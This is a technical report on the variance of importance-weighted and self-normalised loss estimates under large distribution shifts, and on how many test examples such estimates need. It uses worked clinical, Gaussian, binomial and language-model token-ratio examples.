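# Importance-weighted loss estimates under large distribution shifts: their variance and the test data they need

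## Estimating loss on a distribution that was not sampled

Importance weighting estimates an average over one population from a sample of another. People who evaluate machine-learning models use it to predict how a model will perform in a setting where it has not been tested. They average the model's losses on the test examples they already have, giving more weight to examples that are more common in the new setting than in the original one and less weight to those that are rarer. In Monte Carlo simulation, the same technique is called importance sampling. It works well when the two populations are similar. When they differ greatly, a few examples get most of the weight, and the estimate can be far from the true value even though it is right on average.

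Such an estimate is useful in hospitals, for example. Doctors tend to order laboratory tests when they suspect a problem, and they order more of them for sicker patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists this pattern among the biases of routine laboratory data. A test order is therefore evidence of disease, whatever the result, and a diagnostic model trained on hospital records can come to depend on it. If the hospital then starts testing almost everyone, a test order no longer provides that evidence.

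Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, studied a similar case using real data from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital and models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors at that hospital ordered the laboratory test in question for 11% of patients. Doctors at a second hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%, although the patients and the rate of sepsis were similar, and a conventionally trained model was less accurate there. Comparing two hospitals cannot establish that ordering habits caused the drop in accuracy, but a drop is what one would expect.

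They could check because they had diagnoses from both places, but often such data are not available. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give the usual reasons: the outcome may need a specialised assessment, or follow-up may be too patchy to yield enough cases. A testing policy that a hospital is only considering has produced no data.

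### Reweighting the test set

A fixed model is tested on examples drawn from a source distribution P. Each example z includes the inputs, the correct answer and anything else on record, and ℓ(z) is the model's loss on it, which might be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the model's average loss under a target distribution Q, written E_Q[ℓ]. The method needs only these losses from the model, so an evaluator does not need access to the model itself, as Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) point out in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*.

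Define the weight of an example, also called its likelihood ratio, as w(z) = Q(z)/P(z), the number of times likelier it is under the target than under the source. Then multiply and divide by P(z):

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ Q(z) ℓ(z) = Σ P(z) × [Q(z)/P(z)] × ℓ(z) = E_P[w × ℓ]

For continuous data, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums, and the weight becomes w = dQ/dP. The average loss on the target exactly equals the average of weight times loss on the source. Setting ℓ to 1 everywhere shows that the weights average exactly 1 under the source, which is useful for checking a calculation.

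Weights are often simpler than the data distribution, because usually only part of it changes. Thams and colleagues simulate a clinic where half the patients are sick and doctors test about 27% of the healthy and 73% of the sick. Suppose a new policy raises the testing rate among the healthy to 50% and leaves the rate among the sick unchanged. The probability of a record is a product of three factors: the chance of disease, the chance of a test given disease status, and the chance of a particular result given both. Only the second factor has changed, so the other two cancel in the ratio of new to old probability, and the blood results don't need to be modeled. A healthy patient with a test gets weight 0.50/0.27, about 1.9, a healthy patient without one gets 0.50/0.73, about 0.7, and every sick patient gets weight 1.

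Those weights are mild, so the running example from here on uses a larger shift. A test set has 1,000 examples drawn from the source, where one category (say, patients over ninety) makes up 1%, so on average ten of the examples belong to it. In the target, the category makes up 50%. If the test set has exactly ten such examples, each has weight 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each of the other 990 has weight 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. Each group has a total weight of 500, so the ten patients account for half the weight in the estimate.

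Say the model is wrong on 4 of the ten over-nineties and on 99 of the other 990 patients. Its error rate on the test set is 10.3%, and its estimated error rate on the target is (4 × 50 + 99 × 0.505)/1,000, or 25%. One more mistake among the over-nineties would have raised that estimate by five percentage points, compared with a twentieth of a point for one more among the other patients.

### The two estimates

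Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, set out the two standard ways of turning the identity into a number. With n test examples they are:

importance-weighted estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(zᵢ) ℓ(zᵢ)

self-normalised estimate = Σ w(zᵢ) ℓ(zᵢ) / Σ w(zᵢ)

The importance-weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the test sets one might have drawn equals the target loss. Its weakness is that the weights in any one test set need not add up to n. If the thousand examples had included seven people over ninety, the weights would have summed to about 851, and a model that got every case wrong would have had an estimated error rate of 85%. With thirteen people over ninety, the estimate would have been 115%.

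Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes that problem, because the estimate is then always a weighted average of observed losses. It also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as n grows. A group's share of the total weight can still be wrong. With seven people over ninety in the sample, that group holds only 41% of the weight when it should hold half.

A more practical reason to self-normalise is that evaluators often know the weights only up to a constant. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that the plain estimate is unbiased but requires fully normalised distributions. Estimated weights are a common case. Someone with inputs from both populations but outcomes from only one can fit a classifier that predicts which population an input came from. Steingrimsson and colleagues explain that the classifier's odds for target against source are proportional to the weight. When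 there are many variables, estimating those odds is much easier than estimating two densities. The unknown constant reflects the number of examples collected from each population, and it cancels in the self-normalised ratio.

### What has to be true for the identity to hold

Dividing by P(z) makes sense only where P(z) is above zero, so the source must be able to produce everything the target can. Statisticians call this condition positivity, or absolute continuity, and "coverage" describes it well enough. Reweighting cannot make up for a lack of coverage, because it changes only the relative frequency of events already in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will do in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care never occur in an emergency department.

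A failure of coverage is easy to miss. Suppose the source had contained no over-nineties, with the model's error rates unchanged. The true error rate on the target would be 25%, but the plain estimate would converge to 5%, the contribution of the younger half of the target, and the self-normalised estimate to 10%, the error rate in that half. The only visible sign would be that the weights average about 0.5 instead of 1, and self-normalising removes that sign by rescaling them to average 1.

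The other condition is that the average loss, given the variables used for reweighting, is the same in both distributions. In the running example the weights depend only on the category, so the calculation assumes that the model has the same average loss on over-nineties in the target as in the source. If those in the target are frailer and harder to diagnose, the weight of 50 multiplies an average loss that is too low for them.

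Steingrimsson and colleagues state a stronger version that covers any loss, requiring the whole distribution of outcomes given the inputs to be the same in source and target. They warn that matching the average outcome is not enough for squared error. Squared error includes the scatter of outcomes around their average, so a target with the same averages but noisier outcomes has a higher loss. When the stronger version holds, source and target differ only in the distribution of their inputs, which *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) and much of the literature call covariate shift.

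Thams and colleagues observe that changes in testing policy violate the assumption that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays fixed. Whether a doctor ordered a test is one of the model's inputs, and once a hospital tests everyone, the probability of disease given a test order falls. The weights computed above account for this change because they depend on disease status as well as on testing. They instead require the distribution of results among tested patients with a given disease status to stay fixed. That distribution could also change if wider testing catches sick people early, while their blood results still look normal.

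Coverage is easier to test with data than stable loss. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) describes coverage as testable in principle, though hard to test with many variables, and the stability of outcomes as untestable without outcomes from the target. But reweighting was needed because those outcomes were missing. No amount of source data can fix a violation of either condition. The following sections describe difficulties that arise even when both conditions hold.

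### Measuring the size of a shift

The weights determine how far the target distribution is from the source. If every weight is 1, the distributions are identical, and the more unequal the weights, the larger the shift. The common divergences each summarize the weights differently as a single number. The table gives three of them for the running example, and its last column converts each to the scale of a weight.

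| Divergence | Definition | Running example | As a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | average of ln w under the target | 1.61 nats | exp(KL) ≈ 5.0 |
| Chi-square | average of w² under the source, minus 1 | 24.25 | 1 + chi-square = 25.25 |
| Maximum-ratio | ln of the largest weight | 3.91 nats | largest weight = 50 |

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) The numbers in the last column rise, and they always come in this order:

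exp(KL) ≤ 1 + chi-square ≤ maximum weight

Applying the reweighting identity to w itself shows that the average squared weight under the source equals the average weight under the target. So 1 + chi-square is the ordinary mean of the weight under the target, and exp(KL) is its geometric mean. A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary mean, which never exceeds the maximum, so exp(KL) ≤ 1 + chi-square ≤ the maximum weight. In the running example, half of the target has weight 50 and half has weight 0.505, so the ordinary mean is 25.25 and the geometric mean is 5.0.

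All three belong to the family of Rényi divergences, in which the divergence of order r is ln E_P[wʳ] / (r − 1). Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that the limit as r approaches 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + chi-square), and order infinity is the maximum-ratio divergence. They also show that the divergence never decreases as r increases. Higher orders depend more on the few largest weights.

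The measures can be equal or infinitely far apart. If the target contained only the over-nineties, every patient in it would have weight 100, and all three numbers in the last column would be 100. For two normal distributions with the same mean, however, chi-square is infinite once the target's variance is at least twice the source's, although KL remains finite and can be quite small. The usual formula for the variance of the importance-weighted estimate uses the average squared weight, which is how importance sampling can have the infinite variance that Owen (2018) warns of in *Monte Carlo*. However, *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) gives error bounds for the self-normalised estimate that still apply when chi-square is infinite.

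The largest weight also depends on the direction of the shift. If the two distributions are swapped, so that over-nineties make up half of the test set and 1% of the target, the largest weight is only 1.98. A test set in which a category is common therefore gives a good deal of information about a population in which it is rare, while estimating in the other direction is harder.

### One target, the worst target, and the nearest harmful one

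People use a reweighted test set to answer three questions. The first is what the loss would be on a target distribution they know or can describe. For example, a hospital may have already settled on its new testing policy, or an evaluator may know that half the patients will be over ninety.

More often, the future distribution is known only vaguely, and it makes sense to estimate a worst-case loss, which is the highest expected loss over a stated set of target distributions. The result depends heavily on which targets the set includes. In the example of Thams and colleagues, with no limit on how testing may change, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No real hospital would do that, so the set has to exclude it, by capping a divergence from the source distribution or by restricting which parts of the distribution can change.

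The remaining question is how small a shift can raise the loss to a fixed, unacceptable level. If a tiny shift is enough, the model is fragile. Subbaswamy and colleagues ask a similar question when they look for conditions of unsafe use. They conclude that their sepsis model would deteriorate at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, but that doubling the test-ordering rate would reduce its accuracy only slightly. This report defines "stability" more exactly, as the smallest KL divergence from the source at which the expected loss reaches a threshold y.

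This calculation assumes that the running example's error rates, 40% for the over-nineties and 10% for everyone else, are accurate, and uses a threshold of 20% for the overall error rate. If only the share of over-nineties can change, it has to rise to one third to reach the threshold, a shift of about 0.91 nats. If the shift can favour any examples, including those the model gets wrong, about 0.04 nats is enough.

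## Why the variance grows with the shift

In the running example, ten patients account for half the weight in the estimate. Another test set of 1,000 patients from the same source would contain different heavily weighted patients, and perhaps seven or thirteen of them instead of ten. The variance measures how much the estimate changes from one such test set to the next.

Write L for the true loss on the target, E_Q[ℓ]. The importance-weighted estimate averages n independent terms w × ℓ, each with mean L, so its variance is the variance of a single term divided by n:

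variance = (1/n) × (E_P[w² × ℓ²] − L²)

Applying the reweighting identity to w × ℓ² absorbs one factor of w, a step Owen lists as a helpful one:

variance = (1/n) × (E_Q[w × ℓ²] − L²)

When the two distributions are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate has the ordinary variance of a sample mean. Otherwise, the variance depends on the average over the target of each squared loss multiplied by its weight. Heavily weighted examples are more common under the target than under the source, so the variance can be large even though the weights average 1 under the source.

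Suppose the error rates in the running example, 40% for the over-nineties and 10% for everyone else, are the true ones. A loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so E_Q[w × ℓ²] is 0.5 × 50 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.505 × 0.1, or 10.03, and the over-nineties contribute 10 of that. Subtracting L² and dividing by 1,000 gives a variance of about 0.01, or a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so the estimate of 25% could easily have come out at 15% or 35%. With a thousand examples from the target distribution, the standard deviation would have been 1.4 points.

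### Bounds for any model

The exact formula requires the losses on the target, which are what the evaluator is trying to find out. A bound that needs only the weights is easy to get. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then ℓ² is at most 1, and

variance ≤ (1/n) × E_Q[w] = (1 + chi-square)/n

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, prove the same bound for any bounded loss, with the right-hand side multiplied by the square of the largest possible loss. In the running example the bound is 0.025, which allows a standard deviation of up to 16 points, while the true standard deviation is ten.

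No bound much smaller than this can hold for every model. For a model that gets every case wrong, the estimate has a variance of exactly chi-square/n. Here that is a standard deviation of 15.6 points, which fits the earlier swing from 85% to 115%. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri turn this into a general lower bound in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010). If a collection of models includes one that is always wrong, and the test set is not too small for the largest weight, then with some fixed probability the estimate for at least one model is off by at least half the square root of chi-square/n. The probability they guarantee is under 1%, so the result shows how the error scales with chi-square but gives little information about how often large errors happen.

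They also give an upper bound that improves when the model is good. Let d_r be the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order r, so that d₂ is 1 + chi-square and d_∞ is the largest weight. For losses between 0 and 1 and any a ≥ 1,

E_P[w² × ℓ²] ≤ d_(a+1) × L^(1 − 1/a)

The proof applies Hölder's inequality to E_Q[w × ℓ²], which separates the weights from the losses but introduces a higher moment of the weights. At a = 1, the bound is 1 + chi-square and doesn't depend on the loss. As a grows, the bound approaches the largest weight times the target loss. In the running example, the bound is 25.25 at a = 1, 17.7 at a = 2 and 12.5 in the limit, while the true value is 10.03. The improvement is larger for an accurate model. With a target loss of 1% and a largest weight of 50, the limiting bound is 0.5.

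### The self-normalised estimate

Dividing by the sum of the weights changes the variance. The error of the self-normalised estimate is

estimate − L = Σ w(zᵢ) × (ℓ(zᵢ) − L) / Σ w(zᵢ)

With many examples the denominator is close to n, and treating it as exactly n gives

variance ≈ (1/n) × E_Q[w × (ℓ − L)²]

Rebeschini compares the large-sample variances of the two estimates in a lecture. In the variance of the self-normalised estimate, the weights multiply the squared distance of each loss from the target average instead of the squared loss itself. In the running example, self-normalising lowers the standard deviation from 10.0 points to 8.1, but in an example below it nearly doubles the standard deviation.

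The formula is an approximation, and it fails when the test set is so small or the shift so large that the sum of the weights is far from n. Metelli and colleagues point out that the self-normalised estimate can never exceed the largest possible loss, so its variance is always finite when losses are bounded, even where the approximate formula gives infinity. An estimate with finite variance can still be useless, as an estimated error rate would be if it were 0% half the time and 100% the other half.

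### Effective sample size

A variance is hard to judge without something to compare it to, and the natural comparison is with examples drawn from the target. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the standard definition to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong. It is n times the variance of an average over n target examples, divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimate. With the large-sample formula this becomes

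effective sample size ≈ n × E_Q[(ℓ − L)²] / E_Q[w × (ℓ − L)²]

That still depends on the losses. To remove them, assume that under the target the squared distance (ℓ − L)² is uncorrelated with the weight. The denominator then splits into E_Q[w] × E_Q[(ℓ − L)²], the second factor cancels, and what remains is

effective sample size ≈ n / E_Q[w] = n / (1 + chi-square)

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states this assumption in its derivation. Elvira and colleagues reach the same formula by two Taylor approximations and show that it omits the covariance between the weight and the squared distance. They add that Kong and his co-authors admitted they could not guarantee this term was small, and liked the formula because it did not involve the function being averaged.

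For the running example, the formula gives 1,000/25.25, so 1,000 test examples give about as precise an estimate as 40 from the target. The formula's assumption fails here because losses vary more among the over-nineties than among other patients. Including the losses in the calculation gives 28 for the self-normalised estimate and 19 for the plain importance-weighted estimate. The formula still gives the right order of magnitude, which is what people generally use it for.

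Elvira and colleagues found larger gaps in simulations of estimating the mean of a normal distribution from a source centred away from that mean. The formula, computed with sample averages instead of true ones, overstated the effective sample size at every shift they tried, and by more as the shift grew. The large-sample version explains this, because the overstatement is a factor of 1 + δ² for a mean shift of δ standard deviations, or five at two standard deviations.

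Even a correct effective sample size only compares the weighted data with a sample from the target, and that sample may also be inadequate. In another of their examples, the source and target are identical, so weighting loses nothing, but the relative error in estimating the probability of a rare event still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. If a model had an error rate of 1%, it would make no mistakes on a sample of 40 target examples about two times in three.

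### Shifting a Gaussian

The normal distribution shows how quickly these numbers deteriorate. Let the source have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and move the target's mean to δ. The weight at x is the ratio of the two densities:

w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2)

The average of exp(tx) under a standard normal distribution is exp(t²/2). Squaring the weight and using this with t = 2δ gives

E_P[w²] = exp(−δ²) × exp(2δ²) = exp(δ²)

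| Shift δ, in standard deviations | Average squared weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 2 | 55 | 18 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 0.0001 |

When the shift is three standard deviations, half of the source examples have a weight below 0.011. Half of the target distribution lies beyond δ = 3, but a test set of 1,000 source examples has an average of only 1.35 examples there, so one or two examples have to represent half of the target.

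Most of the average of 8,100 comes from examples still further out. The source density times the squared weight is proportional to a normal density centred at 2δ, so for a shift of three these examples lie around six standard deviations from the source mean. Only about one source example in a billion lies beyond that point. The variance formula is correct, but most of the variance comes from test sets too rare to be drawn in practice, so it can be a poor guide to the typical error. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis tie the number of examples needed to exp(KL), which here is exp(δ²/2), or about 90.

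Under an extreme shift, a typical test set can also give estimates that are far too low. Cortes and colleagues note that once the shift is large compared with the range the sample covers, all the weights are probably negligible, so the plain estimates of any event and of its opposite are both close to zero. For example, the largest of 1,000 standard normal values is typically about 3.2. If the target's mean is at 5, only 4% of the target lies below 3.2, so the weights in a typical test set average about 0.04. The estimated error rate and the estimated accuracy would then add up to about 4%. Self-normalising makes them add up to 100%, but the single largest weight then dominates the rest.

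### When the variance is infinite

A target that is wider than the source causes a different problem. Keep both means at 0 and let the target's variance be s² times the source's. For large x the squared weight grows like exp(x² − x²/s²) while the source density shrinks like exp(−x²/2). Their product shrinks only if 1/s² is greater than 1/2, meaning that s² is less than 2. In that case

E_P[w²] = 1/√(s² × (2 − s²))

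and otherwise the average is infinite. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give the formula for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. There the source's variance must be more than half the target's in every direction, so one direction in which the target is too wide is enough to make the average squared weight infinite.

The average squared weight rises abruptly near s² = 2, from 1.15 at s² = 1.5 to 2.3 at 1.9, 7.1 at 1.99 and infinity at 2. By the usual formula, 1,000 examples are equivalent to 141 from a target with 1.99 times the source's variance and to none from a target with twice the variance, although the two targets are nearly identical. Even at s² = 2, an example three standard deviations out has a weight under 7, most test sets of 1,000 would give a reasonable answer, and the estimate still converges to the true loss as n grows. The infinite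 variance comes from very rare examples with enormous weights, which make the usual standard error meaningless.

When the target is much wider than the source, the problem appears even in test sets of ordinary size. Cortes and colleagues work out a case where the two have the same mean but the target has ten times the source's standard deviation. The most extreme of n examples then gets a weight of order n^0.99, which grows almost as fast as the test set, so adding data hardly reduces its influence on the estimate. They also trained classifiers on weighted examples in two dimensions, which is harder than estimating one model's loss but uses the same weights. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 of the target's, just above the limit of 0.71, learning succeeded fairly quickly. When it was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples.

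A heavy-tailed source avoids the problem. Owen's slides list a Student t source, which has much fatter tails than a normal distribution, as safe for a normal target, and a normal source as problematic for a Student t target.

### Many small shifts

Real examples have many features, and their shifts compound. If the features are independent under both distributions, the weight of an example is the product of one ratio per feature, and the average squared weight is the product of the separate averages:

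1 + chi-square = (1 + chi-square₁) × (1 + chi-square₂) × … × (1 + chi-square_d)

Shifting one Gaussian feature by half a standard deviation gives a factor of exp(0.25), or 1.28, and reduces the effective sample size by about a fifth. Shifting 100 independent features by that amount gives exp(25), about 7 × 10¹⁰. Each shift would look modest in a histogram of its feature, but together they affect the weights as much as a single shift of five standard deviations.

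To keep the average squared weight at the 25.25 of the running example, each of 100 features could shift by at most 0.18 standard deviations, and each of 10,000 features by at most 0.018. A similar limit applies outside the Gaussian case. If no weight exceeds 50, the KL divergence is at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats. Because KL adds up across independent features, 100 of them can average at most 0.039 nats each. Good coverage of a target with many features therefore requires that almost none of them shift much.

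Correlation between features can lower or raise the variance. For Gaussians with the same covariance matrix Σ and a mean shift m, Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula for the average squared weight reduces to exp(mᵀΣ⁻¹m). Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 and each shifts by half a standard deviation. The average squared weight is 1.3 if they shift in the same direction and 148 if they shift in opposite directions, because the source then seldom produces the combinations of values that are common in the target.

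Importance weighting can fail with as few as ten shifted variables. Owen simulates a software project with ten tasks of random duration to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. Only 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations ran that long, so he made every task four times as long on average and weighted the results to estimate the probability for the original project. Each task contributes a factor of 16/7, about 2.3, to the average squared weight, and the ten factors multiply to about 3,900. The 10,000 weighted simulations had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them held 43% of the total weight.

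Sanz-Alonso and Wang review earlier work showing that this collapse is general, with the largest normalised weight tending to 1 unless the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension. But the relevant dimension is often far smaller than the number of variables. In Bayesian inference, the setting they study, the data may be informative about only a few of millions of parameters. Similarly, if an evaluator's examples have 1,000 features, only the features that shift add to the variance, because the factors for the others cancel in the density ratio.

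### Long sequences

The same multiplication applies to text. A language model writes a response by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose an evaluator has scored responses from one version of a model and wants to estimate the average loss of the next version without generating new responses. For each token, the evaluator divides its probability under the new version by its probability under the old one, and the weight of the response is the product of these ratios.

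If the ratios are independent and their average square is 1.02, the average squared weight after 1,000 tokens is 1.02^1000, about 4 × 10⁸. Without independence, each added token still multiplies the average squared weight by at least 1.02, provided that the average squared ratio is at least 1.02 whatever text came before.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive the product formula for this setting in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to solve mathematics problems, and recorded the logarithm of the product of the ratios up to each position in the text. At three points in training, its standard deviation grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, so its variance grew roughly in proportion to length. If the log-weight is roughly normal with variance v, the average squared weight is exp(v), which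 then grows exponentially with length. If it grows by a factor of 1.02 per token, the log-weight of a 1,000-token response has a standard deviation of about 4.4, and weights a factor of 80 above or below the median would be common.

Most recent work on these ratios concerns training, where developers reuse responses from a slightly older version of the model to update the current one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the ratios for whole responses as spanning several orders of magnitude on the long records of AI agents, with a few samples dominating each batch. According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), the standard remedy is to weight each token only by its own ratio. This corrects for the old model having chosen that token, but not for its having written the preceding text. *FlashREINFORCE*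 (2026) keeps the token ratios because their variance is lower and bounds the remaining error, which grows with the sum of the differences between the models over the whole sequence.

Another substitute is the geometric mean of the token ratios. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) shows its appeal: if every token's log-ratio lies between −c and c, the product over T tokens can range from exp(−cT) to exp(cT), while the geometric mean stays between exp(−c) and exp(c) at any length. But when used to estimate a loss, the geometric mean removes nearly all of the correction. A 1,000-token response whose true weight is 100 would get a weight of 1.005, and the estimate would be close to the old model's average loss. These substitutes may be good enough for choosing the direction of a small training step, but they don't estimate the new model's loss.

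Zhang and colleagues use the product of the ratios up to the current token and drop the later ones. This is unbiased for any quantity that the text so far determines, because the later ratios average 1 and add only noise. An evaluator can do the same when the loss is a sum over steps. If the average squared ratio is 1.02 per token, the average squared weight for a loss incurred by token 100 is 7.2, which is manageable. Dropping later ratios does not help when the loss depends on the finished response, such as whether the final answer is correct. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that a reward for the whole response should be weighted by the whole response's ratio, but still recommends capping that ratio because of its variance.

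### Large weights where the loss is small

The chi-square bound on the variance allows for the worst possible pattern of losses. A large weight increases the variance only through its product with the loss, so the bound can be far above the actual variance. The table compares three models on the running example, with 1,000 test examples and the same weights for each. Its last two columns show how many target examples would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula gives 40 for every model.

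| Error rate, over-nineties / others | Standard deviation, plain | Standard deviation, self-normalised | Worth in target examples, plain | Worth in target examples, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 10% | 10.0 points | 8.1 points | 19 | 28 |
| 25% / 25% | 7.9 points | 6.9 points | 30 | 40 |
| 0% / 10% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 2,090 | 553 |

In the last row, patients over ninety have weights of 50 but losses of zero, so they add nothing to the plain estimate however many are sampled. All the uncertainty comes from the younger patients. The source has more of them than the target, so its 1,000 examples give a more precise estimate than 1,000 target examples would. The self-normalised estimate is less precise than the plain one because its denominator still depends on the number of patients over ninety.

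Importance sampling was designed to exploit this effect. In the limit, a source density proportional to Q × ℓ would make w × ℓ the same for every example, and the plain estimate would have no variance. Owen's project simulation gets part of the way there. When he slowed down only the four tasks on the critical path, those whose delay holds up the whole project, 200,000 simulations had an effective sample size of about 7,470. Yet the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with ordinary simulation, so the 200,000 simulations were as precise as about 240 million ordinary ones. The largest weights went to projects that finished quickly, which had a loss of zero.

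Evaluators seldom get to choose their source in this way, and the usual pattern is probably less favourable. A model trained on data resembling the source has seen few of the examples that get large weights, and is likely to make more mistakes on them. A small test set also can't establish that the loss is low where the weights are high. If the model's true error rate on people over ninety were 26%, it would still make no mistakes on a sample of ten of them one time in twenty. With that error rate, the target error rate would be 18% instead of 5%, and the true standard deviation of the plain estimate would be eight points instead of half a point.

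## How many examples one known target needs, and how to tell when there are too few

Under a large shift, choosing n so that the variance bound, (1 + chi-square)/n, is small can require far more data than an accurate estimate usually needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis found that n must be about exp(KL) for the estimate to be close to the true loss with high probability, as long as the log-weights of most target examples are close to their average.

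### The threshold at exp(KL)

Suppose each test example is a record with 100 independent yes-or-no features. Each feature is a yes in half of the source records and in 70% of the target records. The number of yeses then follows a Binomial(100, 0.5) distribution in the source and a Binomial(100, 0.7) distribution in the target, a pair that Chatterjee and Diaconis use as an example. A yes multiplies a record's weight by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and a no multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The KL divergence is therefore

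100 × (0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6) = 8.23 nats

and exp(KL) is about 3,700. A record with 70 yeses, the average number in the target, has exactly that weight. A record with 50, the average in the source, has a weight of 0.00016, and only about one source record in 25,000 has 70 yeses or more.

The first half of the theorem covers test sets larger than exp(KL). Write n = exp(KL + t) with t ≥ 0, and let R be the root-mean-square loss on the target, which is at most 1 for losses between 0 and 1. Then

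average of |estimate − L| ≤ R × [exp(−t/4) + 2 × √Pr_Q(ln w > KL + t/2)]

where Pr_Q is a probability under the target. To see where the two terms come from, split the examples at the weight c = exp(KL + t/2). Below c, the average of w² × ℓ² under the source is at most c × R², so that part of the estimate has a standard deviation of at most R × √(c/n), which is R × exp(−t/4). The examples above c may be missing from the test set altogether, and the second term bounds the harm from that.

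The second half covers test sets that are too small. Let n = exp(KL − t), and take a model that is always wrong, so that its true loss is 1. For any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(estimate ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + Pr_Q(ln w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ)

Examples with weights above c = exp(KL − t/2) are at least c times rarer in the source than in the target, so their total probability in the source is at most 1/c. The chance that n examples include any of them is therefore at most n/c, which equals exp(−t/2) when n = exp(KL − t). Without them, the estimate reflects only the part of the target with weights of at most c, which is tiny if the log-weights cluster around KL.

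The lower limit is proved only for the worst case, a constant loss of 1 on every example. Estimating a particular model's loss may take far fewer examples, for instance if the model makes no mistakes where the weights are large. But a guarantee made before seeing the losses requires about exp(KL) examples.

Both halves contain the probability that a target example's log-weight differs from its average by more than t/2. These probabilities become small only when t is several times the standard deviation of the log-weight, which here is 3.9 nats. Since exp(3.9) is about 50, the estimate goes from useless to accurate over a range that extends at least a factor of 50 on either side of 3,700 examples. This transition becomes sharper relative to KL as the number of features grows, because KL grows in proportion to that number and the standard deviation only as its square root. With 10,000 such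 features, KL would be 823 nats and the standard deviation 39.

The table shows how gradual the transition is with 100 features. Its middle column gives the median, over possible test sets, of the highest number of yeses in any record.

| Test examples | Typical highest number of yeses | Share of the target at or below that number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 66 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 69 | 45% |
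| 100,000 | 71 | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 74 | 84% |
| 10,000,000 | 76 | 92% |

A test set can represent only the part of the target that it covers, so the last column is roughly the estimated error rate of the always-wrong model. With 3,700 examples, that estimate would be 37%. In this example, it takes about exp(KL) examples to get the right order of magnitude, and usually a few million to get within a tenth of the truth.

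When the log-weights do not cluster, exp(KL) can be a badly misleading guide to the number of examples needed. In the running example, where people over ninety make up 1% of the source and half of the target, exp(KL) is 5, but a test set of five patients has only a 5% chance of including anyone over ninety. The average log-weight over the target is 1.61, which is far from both the 3.9 for people over ninety and the −0.7 for everyone else.

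The self-normalised estimate has nearly the same threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis needed a different loss to prove that small test sets fail for it, because dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate exactly right for a model that is always wrong. Their example is equivalent to a model that is right on ordinary records and wrong on heavily weighted ones. If the model is right on every record with up to 66 yeses and wrong on all the others, its true error rate on the target is 78%. About 65% of test sets with 1,000 records include no record with more than 66 yeses, so their estimated error rate is 0%.

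### Why the variance gives a larger number

For the same pair of distributions, the average squared weight is (0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5)^100, or 1.16^100, which is about 2.8 million and 750 times exp(KL). As with the shifted normal distribution, the average squared weight depends mostly on examples that are very rare in the source, in this case records with about 84 yeses. Fewer than one source record in 700 billion has that many. These records have less influence on KL because it averages the logarithm of the weight.

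Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses the same argument to derive lower limits on the number of examples from the KL divergence and from the chi-square divergence. The normalised weights of n examples differ most from equal weights when one example holds all the weight. The KL divergence from equal weights is then ln n, and the chi-square divergence is n − 1. If the true divergence between target and source is larger than the corresponding maximum, no weighting of n examples can reproduce it.

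The precise result allows some tolerance. If

n < exp((KL − δ)/(1 + ε))/(1 + ε)

then with probability at least one half, either the weights average more than 1 + ε or the reweighted estimate of KL itself is off by more than δ. A similar condition holds for chi-square. With both tolerances at 0.1, the binomial example needs at least 1,500 examples by the KL condition and 2.3 million by the chi-square condition.

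The larger condition does not contradict Chatterjee and Diaconis because the two conditions concern different losses. Below the chi-square limit, the estimate of the average of w under the target can be inaccurate, but this average treats the weight itself as the loss. It is 2.8 million here, and an evaluator measuring an error rate does not use such a loss. Sanz-Alonso recommends the chi-square condition when the average squared weight is finite and the KL condition when it is infinite.

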